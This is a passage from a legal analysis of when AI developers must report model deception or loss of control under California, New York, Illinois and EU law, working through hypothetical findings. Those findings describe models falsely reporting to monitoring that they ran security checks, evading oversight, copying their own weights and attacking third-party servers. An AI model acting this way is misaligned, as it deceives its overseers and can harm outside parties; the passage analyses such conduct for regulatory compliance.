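A narrow reading requires that this deception could credibly lead to harm on the scale set by the statute. The developer would ask what the model could do with the access and skills it had, and whether the episode made such harm materially more likely. The amendment history supports this reading, since the legislature added the condition to a draft that already covered deception. Deception alone therefore cannot be enough. The word "demonstrates" also supports it, because it is stronger than "suggests".

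One argument for a broad reading is that developers rely on monitoring to catch every kind of dangerous action, so a model that can deceive it weakens many safeguards at once. Another is that evading the developer's control is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk.

The two readings can give different answers for the same numbers. Suppose the developer had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model would attempt a catastrophic act in a given year, and had relied on monitoring to stop 99% of attempts, leaving a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. The finding then shows that monitoring would stop only half of attempts, so the risk is now 1 in 20,000, fifty times as high.

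On the broad reading, a fiftyfold increase is plainly material. The deception is also a reason to raise the original estimate of 1 in 10,000. But a catastrophic risk must itself be a "foreseeable and material risk", and on the narrow reading 1 in 20,000 may not be material. The statutes do not resolve this. It would be unwise to treat 1 in 20,000 as trivial with 50 lives at stake, but few developers could defend estimates this precise.

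A more practical test is whether the deception defeated a safeguard that the developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk relied on, and whether the model has the capabilities and access to exploit that failure. If both are true, the developer would have difficulty explaining to a regulator why the risk had not materially increased.

### Applying the definition to the four findings

| | Deception of the developer's controls or monitoring | Outside a test designed to elicit it | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Incident report |
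|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding A | No conduct seen | No conduct to place | Not shown | Not required |
| Finding B | Yes, within the test | No | Possible, but irrelevant here | Not required |
| Finding C | Yes | Yes | Depends on the facts | Required if the deception demonstrates the risk |
| Finding D | Yes | Yes | Easier to show | Probably required |

Whether Finding C must be reported depends on the model's task, access and abilities. In two versions of the finding, the model tells the company's monitoring system that it ran a required check, and the log shows that it did not. In the first, the model was editing an internal sales dashboard and could reach nothing else, so a report is probably not due. In the second, the model was changing the software that supervises other models, it had access to thousands of company machines, and earlier tests had shown that it could carry out cyberattacks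 on its own. A report is probably due in that case, even if the false statement is word for word the same.

Finding D adds damage to a third party's systems. If the damage is $5 million and nobody is hurt, it doesn't meet the statutory definition of catastrophic harm or loss of control, so only the deception definition can apply. The damage helps satisfy that definition because it shows that the model can act outside the company without supervision. The developer should still explain how the conduct bears on harm as large as the statute specifies. If the systems belonged to a hospital and the loss of control injured a patient, the event would be reportable without any finding of deception.

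The definition also leaves out dangers that have not yet become incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that SB 53 does not require a company to tell OES about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If a model openly escapes its developer's control but has not yet injured anyone, the escape may not count as a critical safety incident in either state.

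### When the deadlines start

The table shows what starts each deadline, assuming the safety team delivers complete evidence of a reportable incident at 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027.

| | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Deadline in the example | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the critical safety incident | 15 days | Tuesday 16 February | OES |
| New York | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | Thursday 4 February, 09:00 | The DFS office |
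| Both states, urgent cases | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Tuesday 2 February, 09:00, if the danger was clear from the start | An appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency |

The California date excludes the day of discovery from the count. A developer that wants to avoid any dispute about this can file by 15 February. New York's deadline is set in hours, and its reporting provision makes no exception for nights or weekends.

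Summaries of these rules can mislead readers about when the deadlines start. The Assembly committee's synopsis gives California's limit as 15 days "of the incident", but the statute counts from discovery. For New York, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a description in which the 72 hours run from a determination. The enacted text adds a second trigger, reasonable belief. When comparing New York's rule with California's, Morrison Foerster describes the window as 72 hours "following a critical safety incident", though it gives both triggers correctly elsewhere.

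The second trigger, reasonable belief, matters because a company can delay a formal determination by postponing the meeting where it would be made. New York's provision joins the two triggers with "or", so a developer might claim that it can choose the later one. But a company normally has a reasonable belief before it makes a determination, so that reading would leave the second trigger with almost no effect, and following the earlier trigger is safer.

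Suppose instead that the evidence develops gradually, as in the earlier timeline. An engineer finds the model's false report at 11:00 on Tuesday 2 February, and a colleague rules out a test as the explanation at 16:00. At 10:00 on Wednesday, the risk team concludes that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York deadline would be 11:00 on Friday, 16:00 on Friday or 10:00 on Saturday, depending on which of these times starts the clock. At 11:00 on Tuesday the company did not yet know whether the session was a test, so it can argue that it lacked a reasonable belief that every condition was satisfied. That argument is much weaker by 16:00. If the company already knew what the model could do and what it had access to, it also had the facts about risk, even though nobody had written down the conclusion. The Friday afternoon deadline is therefore the most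 likely, and filing before 11:00 on Friday avoids the dispute.

California's term "discovering" is less precise. If the company discovered the incident on Tuesday, its report is due on Wednesday 17 February. If discovery required the risk team's conclusion, the report is due on Thursday 18 February. No ruling settles whether a developer can discover an incident before applying the legal definition. Developers have 15 days to report, so they have little reason to rely on the extra day.

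Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to have internal procedures that let staff distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident within New York's 72-hour deadline. For deception, this means having the risk team start work as soon as engineers suspect a false report from a model, because the team has little time to find the logs, rule out that the behavior occurred in a test, and assess catastrophic risk.

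### Urgent disclosures

The 24-hour duty applies only if there is already a critical safety incident. The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the imminent danger, which may be later than when it discovers the incident. In Finding D, the company might learn on Monday that its model damaged a hospital's computers, and on Wednesday that the damage had disabled equipment that patients depended on. The 24 hours would start on Wednesday.

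The disclosure goes to the appropriate authority for the incident, which can be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The Assembly committee gives the example of a developer that detects its model helped develop a bioweapon, and explains that law enforcement can respond faster than OES.

An urgent disclosure does not replace the ordinary report. According to the committee's analysis, a developer would still have 15 days to report to OES. New York's provision has the same structure, so a developer there should also plan to file twice, although there is no similar commentary on that provision.

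### What a report contains and who can see it

The required contents are brief. Under section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the reporting mechanism must include four items, and New York's list is the same. For the more serious version of Finding C, they might read:

- Date of the incident: 29 January 2027.
- Why it qualifies: outside any test, the model gave the developer's monitoring system a false report about a security check. The check protected software that supervises other models, and the model has shown that it can carry out cyberattacks.
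- Short and plain statement: the model skipped the check, reported that it had passed, and changed the software. The company has found no effect outside its own systems and is still investigating.
- Associated with internal use: yes.

The date reported is when the model acted, although the deadline runs from when the company later learned the relevant facts. Neither list includes transcripts, activations, model weights or a plan for correcting the problem. The second item is the most demanding because the company must give a legal reason as well as a description. A company that wanted to report Finding A voluntarily could not honestly complete that item.

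Both states let a developer amend its report if it learns more, so it can file before it finishes investigating. The first report should separate what the developer has confirmed from what it suspects. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. New York's report is due first, so the developer should expect officials to compare it with the one California receives up to twelve days later.

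OES and the DFS office must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. The regulator may therefore hear about an episode from someone else even if the developer decides not to report it.

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in both states, but officials may share them with other parts of government. In California, the Attorney General or OES may send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, and must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may send reports to other governmental entities. It does not have to consider these risks, but the exemption expressly continues to apply after the transfer.

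The exemptions refer to reports submitted to OES or the DFS office, so an urgent disclosure to a police department does not clearly qualify. Other rules may protect that disclosure, but the developer should not assume that the AI statutes do.

In both states, the regulator may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated standard can then meet the state's incident-reporting duty by complying with it. New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report when it sends the report to federal authorities.

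### What New York changed

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a different trigger, the "safety incident". According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, this meant a known case of "critical harm", or one of four events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a frontier model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
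- theft, misuse, accidental release, unauthorized access to or escape of the model's weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of the model.

The original law defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or a model's criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention, according to Cozen O'Connor's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident to the state's Attorney General and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, starting when they learned of the incident or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The current law keeps the reasonable-belief trigger.

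In a memorandum on signing that version, Governor Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The 2026 amendments replaced the definition of a safety incident with California's and directed the reports to DFS instead. The new definition is more specific about deception, but it omits several events that the old one covered.

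The change removed one of the four findings, Finding B, from incident reporting. The 2025 definition had no exception for evaluations. If testers gave the model an opportunity to deceive them but did not ask it to, its deception was arguably autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. On that reading, the developer would have had to report the deception if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If the testers had told the model to deceive them, the case for reporting would have been weaker. Under the current law, neither version of the test requires an incident report.

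Finding A was probably outside both definitions, because an internal signal is not clearly "behavior". Findings C and D could have qualified in 2025 as autonomous conduct or failures of control, and they can still qualify as deception. For these two findings, the risk must now be "materially" greater, but the harm threshold is more than 50 casualties instead of 100, and the current definition of catastrophic risk includes evasion of the developer's control.

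The largest loss of coverage concerns a model that attacks another company's computers without being asked to, does not try to deceive its developer, and injures nobody. None of the four findings describes this case. The 2025 text would have covered it if the attack gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the current text covers it only if the damage reaches the catastrophic scale.

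California's law has the same gap. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. OpenAI has also called on California to expand the safeguards in SB 53, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

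## American duties that apply without an incident

California and New York do not require an incident report for Finding A (an internal signal of concealment), Finding B (deception in a test built to elicit it), or the milder versions of Finding C. Large developers' other duties can still lead them to disclose such a finding to the state or the public. They must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each model they release. They also must not mislead people about catastrophic risk.

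### Confidential summaries of internal risk

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large frontier developer to give OES a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from its own use of its frontier models. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies in writing. New York uses nearly the same words, but the DFS office has to agree to any other schedule, so a developer there would have to report every three months until the office did.

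Suppose the company in the example sent OES its last summary on 31 December 2026. If management learns of Finding B on 1 February 2027, the next summary is due 58 days later, on 31 March. A report of a critical safety incident discovered on the same day would be due on 16 February. New York's statute sets no due date for the first summary, but three months after the act takes effect would be about 1 April. Both statutes also mention "written updates, as appropriate", which could mean updates to the schedule or to the summaries. If it means the summaries, the company should not wait until the end of March to report a finding that overturns the last one.

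Neither statute lists what a summary must contain. The phrase "any assessment" covers only assessments the developer has made. If the safety team files Finding A away without assessing what it means for catastrophic risk, then on a literal reading there is nothing to summarize. Once the risk team has drawn a conclusion, that conclusion belongs in the summary. For Finding B, an informative entry might read: "In a January test, the model gave its testers false reports in 14 of 200 runs. We have not seen this in ordinary use. We have lowered our estimate of how many dangerous actions our monitoring would stop." An entry that mentioned only the lower estimate might be lawful, but OES would learn much less from it.

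The two states also differ in who may see a summary. California's OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The state's provision on sharing reports with other parts of government covers incident reports and reports from employees but does not mention these summaries, according to the text in Counsel Stack. New York's office may send summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General, who enforces the act, so a summary filed there is more likely to reach someone who can sue. New York's annual public report may also include any information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, so it could in principle describe a pattern that appeared only in the summaries, whereas California's equivalent covers only incidents.

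### The published framework

Both states require large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that addresses ten topics. Several bear directly on findings of deception: how the developer sets capability thresholds, how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, how it identifies critical safety incidents, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, which expressly includes the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A developer that never assesses internal risk would have trouble meeting these requirements.

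Neither state sets a maximum level of risk or prescribes a test, so the effect of a finding depends largely on what the company has promised. If its framework reads, "We will reassess internal use whenever interpretability evidence suggests concealment," ignoring a well-supported Finding A would break state law. If the framework reads only, "We consider all relevant evidence," a regulator would struggle to show a breach. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Both states require frameworks to cover the same ten topics, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. A vague framework is therefore somewhat easier to challenge in New York, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' required frameworks identical.

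OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows what a company may commit to. It sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations.
- **Tier 2:** it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control.

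Finding B could be evidence for Tier 1 or Tier 2, depending on how much prompting the deception took and how many kinds of test it defeated. Finding A is harder to place because the tiers describe what a model can do. However, OpenAI says it may run lighter evaluations when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has materially changed. A concealment signal that held up when checked would be such a reason.

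OpenAI describes most of these loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It also says its process covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. The statutory topic is broader, since it concerns catastrophic risk from internal use generally and includes circumvention as one example.

A company may change its framework after a finding, but it must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. If Finding B led the company to add rules on deception on 2 February, it would have to publish them by 4 March. The justification might reveal something about the finding, although neither statute requires the company to describe it. The same procedure applies if the company loosens a rule that the finding has made inconvenient.

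### Transparency reports at release

The transparency report that every frontier developer publishes at release must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model, can serve as the report. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview discloses more than the summaries the statutes require.

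If the company had obtained Finding B before releasing its model in late 2026, and had used it in assessing catastrophic risk, the finding would have belonged in the transparency report. In February 2027 the model is already on sale, and neither statute expressly requires the company to update the report. The finding might then become public only when the company releases its next model or a substantially modified version of this one. Retraining the model to remove the deception could count as a substantial modification, and the company's framework must explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

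A company does not have to issue a transparency report for a model it keeps internal, because "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. Giving the model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI had classed the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity. At that level, the company's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the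 model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxies. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

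The Midas Project's point about timing is strong, because the framework does little to bind a developer that can decide what a rule means in the same document that announces the model. A company could do the same after an awkward internal finding, by saying that its promise to respond to "evidence of deception" never covered interpretability signals.

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the second accusation, which came in September. OpenAI had published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May as its framework under SB 53. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them a risk tier, including for loss of control. OpenAI had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not assess loss of control. OpenAI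 said it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

The newer framework gives OpenAI a partial defence. In it, OpenAI says that it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and it does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. But OpenAI also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and that it documents its assessment results in its transparency reports. SB 53 separately requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework. If the Midas Project is right that OpenAI published no loss-of-control assessment, that omission is harder to defend than the missing tier numbers. It also matters more for Findings A and B, since a public account of a model's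 deception would most naturally appear under loss of control.

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on either accusation. In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### False and misleading statements

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers statements outside published documents, such as those in a confidential summary, an interview or a presentation to investors. It does not require a company to volunteer information.

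The exception covers a statement only if it was both reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose an executive has not asked the safety team about Finding B and sincerely tells reporters on 3 February that the company's monitoring would catch any model that tried to evade its control. She may have acted in good faith, but the statement was probably not reasonable.

The company could truthfully say more under Finding A. It could still say "We have not observed the model deceiving our monitoring in ordinary use," but saying "we have seen no sign of concealment" would be risky once a researcher had ruled out the innocent explanations. Even the first statement could mislead if the company presented it as everything it knew about loss-of-control risk.

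A statement that was accurate in November 2026 may be inaccurate by February 2027, and neither statute specifies whether leaving it on a website counts as making it again. A cautious company would correct it. General consumer law can also apply. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company misled the public in violation of the state's unfair-competition law.

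### Where Findings A and B would appear

| | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential summary to the state | Only if the company considers the signal when assessing internal risk | Yes, once the company assesses what the test implies for internal use |
| Action under the framework | Depends on whether the framework covers internal signals | More likely, because frameworks usually rely on test results |
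| Transparency report | At the next release, if the signal affected a risk assessment | At the next release, if the test formed part of a risk assessment |
| Public statements | No duty to speak, but the company may not deny having the signal if that would mislead people about catastrophic risk | No duty to speak, but the company may not claim that its tests found no deception if that would mislead people about catastrophic risk |

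The company could lawfully not disclose Finding A if a researcher traced the signal to a spy novel in the model's input, since the signal would then be irrelevant to any risk assessment. It could also withhold Finding B from the public until its next release, although the state should learn of it sooner through the confidential summary.

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold does not have to produce a framework or summaries, and its transparency reports need not discuss catastrophic risk. It could keep both findings to itself indefinitely as long as it did not mislead anyone about that risk. According to AGORA, SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so secrecy terms in a defence contract might override a reporting duty. New York's act has no such clause.

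Neither state requires a developer to look for deception by any particular method, and a company that never runs a probe will never have Finding A. In August 2026, as Chen reported, OpenAI proposed that California require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. Such monitoring would help uncover something like Finding D, but not a signal of concealment.

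### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees who think the company is wrong to keep a finding quiet may have whistleblower protection. SB 53 added rules to California's Labor Code that protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher who investigated Finding A would probably qualify, but a sales manager who only heard about it would not. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly leaves intact.

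To be protected, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Finding A alone would rarely show such a danger. But if the company told OES in March that it had seen no sign of concealment, the researcher could reasonably believe that the statement was misleading. Her protection may therefore depend more on how the company handled the finding than on how alarming it was.

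The rules protect an employee who takes her concern to federal officials or the Attorney General, to a manager with authority over her, or to a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee may also use the state's whistleblower hotline. The rules do not list journalists or OES, even though OES accepts incident reports from the public.

These rules apply to foundation models as well as frontier models. A covered employee could therefore raise concerns about a model trained with only 6 × 10^25 operations, even if the developer argued that the model was too small for an incident report.

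Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the information indicates either of the same two problems. The company must update her monthly on its investigation. At least quarterly, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors, except any she has accused. If managers had kept Finding A out of the quarterly summary, an employee could still use this channel to bring it to the board, and the directors could not later deny having been told.

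An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show that her protected disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Wilson Sonsini notes that she can seek an injunction and recover attorney's fees. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about employee reports, so the public may eventually learn that employees raised concerns of this kind.

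The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Morrison Foerster points out, though it leaves employees' rights under other laws intact.

### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, enacted in 2026, imposes framework, transparency and incident-reporting duties that broadly follow those of California and New York. It also requires an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors. California's statute already requires such updates and summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California's approach.

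The main new requirement is an annual audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, the company must hire an independent third party to examine its compliance. The law sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists further requirements on access, record-keeping and publication of the results.

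Two law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it covers compliance with the act's obligations and the company's internal controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits it to the act's framework requirements. Under Skadden's description, an auditor would have reason to ask how the company decides whether an event is a reportable incident, and could read the file on a Finding C that the company decided not to report. Under Morrison Foerster's, the auditor would mainly check whether the company followed its own procedures.

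Even a narrow audit could turn up an unreported finding. Suppose the company's framework requires a written risk review whenever a model deceives its testers. The auditor picks ten evaluations from the past year and asks for the reviews. One of the ten repeats the test in Finding B, with the same result, and the company has no review for it. While only checking paperwork, the auditor would discover both the missing review and the test result that should have prompted it. An audit is much less likely to reveal Finding A if the signal never left a researcher's notes and the framework does not mention interpretability.

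## Serious incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act generally requires an incident report only after harm has occurred, whereas California and New York can require a report about a deceptive model before anyone is harmed. Article 55(1)(c), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

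Every provider of a systemic-risk model must report serious incidents, as defined in Article 3(49) of the Act, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice. The article that imposes this duty does not set a deadline in days, and most of the practical detail is in the Code. A provider that does not rely on the Code has to satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

### The four kinds of harm

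A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms are undefined or vague. The closest thing to an official explanation is the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73, a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the draft expressly excludes model providers' duty under Article 55(1)(c). Because both duties use the same definition, model providers can still use the draft's interpretations, but the Commission may interpret the terms differently for models.

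- **Death or serious harm to a person's health.** The draft counts life-threatening illness, hospitalisation, temporary or permanent impairment and serious psychological conditions. One victim is enough.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** The disruption must be both. A power cut that engineers reverse within an hour would not qualify, but the draft treats the loss of essential records, such as patient data, as irreversible.
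- **Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.** The draft limits this to serious violations that affect many people.
- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the asset for its intended purpose, and it should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

The list does not include deceiving the developer. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls the fundamental-rights category a partial exception to the harm requirement, because a company can infringe an obligation before anyone suffers a loss. If a model copies a million customers' medical records into an unsecured folder, the company may have broken data-protection law even if nobody ever opens the folder. Gomez and colleagues also consider this category hard to use, because a developer would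 first have to list every relevant obligation, decide what would infringe each one, and work out how an infringement would show up in its own data.

The words "or indirectly" widen the definition. Under the draft guidance, an AI system can cause harm through a human decision that relies on its output, as when a wrong analysis of a scan leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. A model's deception could also cause harm indirectly. Suppose a model falsely reports to its developer's monitoring system that it has tested a software update for hospitals. An engineer trusts the report and ships the update, equipment fails, and a patient needs emergency surgery. The false report indirectly led to serious harm to health, even though the model never accessed the hospital's computers.

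Longer causal chains are harder to assess. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes one system and one simple causal chain, although harm can also come from several AI systems reacting to each other.

### A definition about systems and a duty on models

The definition of a serious incident refers to an "AI system", but Article 55 binds providers of models. Under Recital 97, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A provider could therefore argue that misconduct by a model without these parts is not a serious incident.

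That argument would rarely help with the kind of conduct in Findings C and D. A model that edits files, runs commands and reports to a monitor does so through software that connects it to those tools, and the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include the model and that software together. The Code also avoids most of the problem because its test is whether the "involvement" of the signatory's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly, regardless of who built the system around it.

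It is less clear whether the duty covers models that are still in development. Recital 115 says a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The *Code of Practice* (2025) applies its reporting commitment "along the entire model lifecycle", and its glossary defines use to include use by the signatory itself. But Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market. Recital 115 can help interpret that article but cannot override it. The company in the example could not use this exclusion for the model it has already put on sale, but it could try to use it for a successor model that caused damage during training.

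### Deadlines under the Code

Commitment 9 of the Code's safety chapter sets fixed periods for reporting "without undue delay". The dates below assume that the company has signed the chapter and became aware of its model's involvement in a serious incident at 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Wednesday 3 February |
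| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | Saturday 6 February |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Thursday 11 February |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Tuesday 16 February |

The periods of 2, 10 and 15 days match those in Article 73 for high-risk systems, and the Code added the five-day category. Commitment 9 does not extend a deadline that falls on a weekend, so a careful company would file a cybersecurity report by Friday 5 February. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances" but does not define that phrase.

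These deadlines are outer limits. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a company that had a complete report ready on 2 February but held it until 16 February might still have delayed unduly.

The company must report even without proof that its model caused the harm, if it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. This is close to New York's reasonable-belief trigger.

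The reporting deadline is unclear if the harm grows. Suppose the company learns on 1 February that its model damaged a hospital's computers, and on 8 February that a patient has died as a result. If the ten days run from when it learned of the damage, the report of the death is due on 11 February. If the death starts a new period, the report is due on 18 February. The first reading would be impossible to follow if the patient died on 12 February, because the deadline would already have passed. The second makes more sense, but a company that is already in contact with the AI Office has little reason to wait.

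Signatories also have to look for incidents. They must review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easier for customers, users and others to report problems. They should also consider the methods the Code suggests for monitoring a model after release. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office said this monitoring can include analysing how people use a model, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

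### Cybersecurity breaches and copied weights

The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) does not include them. A signatory therefore has to decide whether it must report a breach that caused none of the four harms listed in that article.

The argument against reporting relies on the Code's glossary, under which the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. On this view, a breach is a serious incident only if it causes a listed harm, and the Code merely shortens the deadline. If an intrusion wrecked a company's servers, for example, the report would be due in 5 days instead of the 15 allowed for other property damage.

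The argument for reporting is that Measure 9.3 lists a serious breach alongside the statutory harms as a possible result of the model's involvement, without requiring the breach to cause further harm. Under the glossary, "including" also introduces the minimum content of a term, so cyberattacks and exfiltration of weights always count as serious breaches.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives some indication of how officials might approach the dispute, although it interprets Commitment 8, on who inside a company manages systemic risk, and does not deal with incident reports. It considers wording, context and purpose, together with *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect. That principle favours reporting. A model that copies its weights usually leaves the originals intact and may injure nobody,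 so the Code's express reference to such copying would rarely matter if a listed harm were also necessary.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published guidance on Commitment 9 that settles whether a company must report a harmless breach. The case for reporting is stronger for a company that has signed the Code. Because a voluntary code cannot add to the Act's definition, a company that has not signed could probably leave such a breach unreported. A signatory that did the same might not break the Act, but it would have trouble claiming that it complied by following the Code.

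The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. A model that opened its stored weights without permission would therefore meet the definition even if it never moved them. Read literally, the definition would also cover a coding agent that moved its own weights at an engineer's request, which is very unlikely to be intended.

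If the company discovered at 09:00 on 1 February that its model had copied its weights to a rented server, it would have until 6 February to tell the AI Office. In California and New York, copied weights count as a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured. Without a death or injury, the company would have to report the event there only if it met another part of the definition, most likely the one on deception.

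### What the reports contain

The initial report covers seven items. If the model in Finding D had damaged the servers of a logistics company in Rotterdam, the entries might read:

1. **Dates:** 29 to 30 January 2027.
2. **Harm and victim:** a logistics company lost the use of 60 servers. The estimated damage is $5 million.
3. **Chain of events:** the model skipped a security check, told our monitoring that it had run the check, entered the victim's network with a stored password and deleted files.
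4. **Model:** the exact version involved.
5. **Available evidence:** the session transcript, command logs and the victim's server logs.
6. **Response:** we have cut the model's network access and are searching other sessions.
7. **Recommendation to the authorities:** warn other companies that use the same remote-access software.

The company reports what it knows and records what is still unknown. It should be careful with the sixth item. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act requires notifications to be precise and faithful about the measures a provider proposes, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

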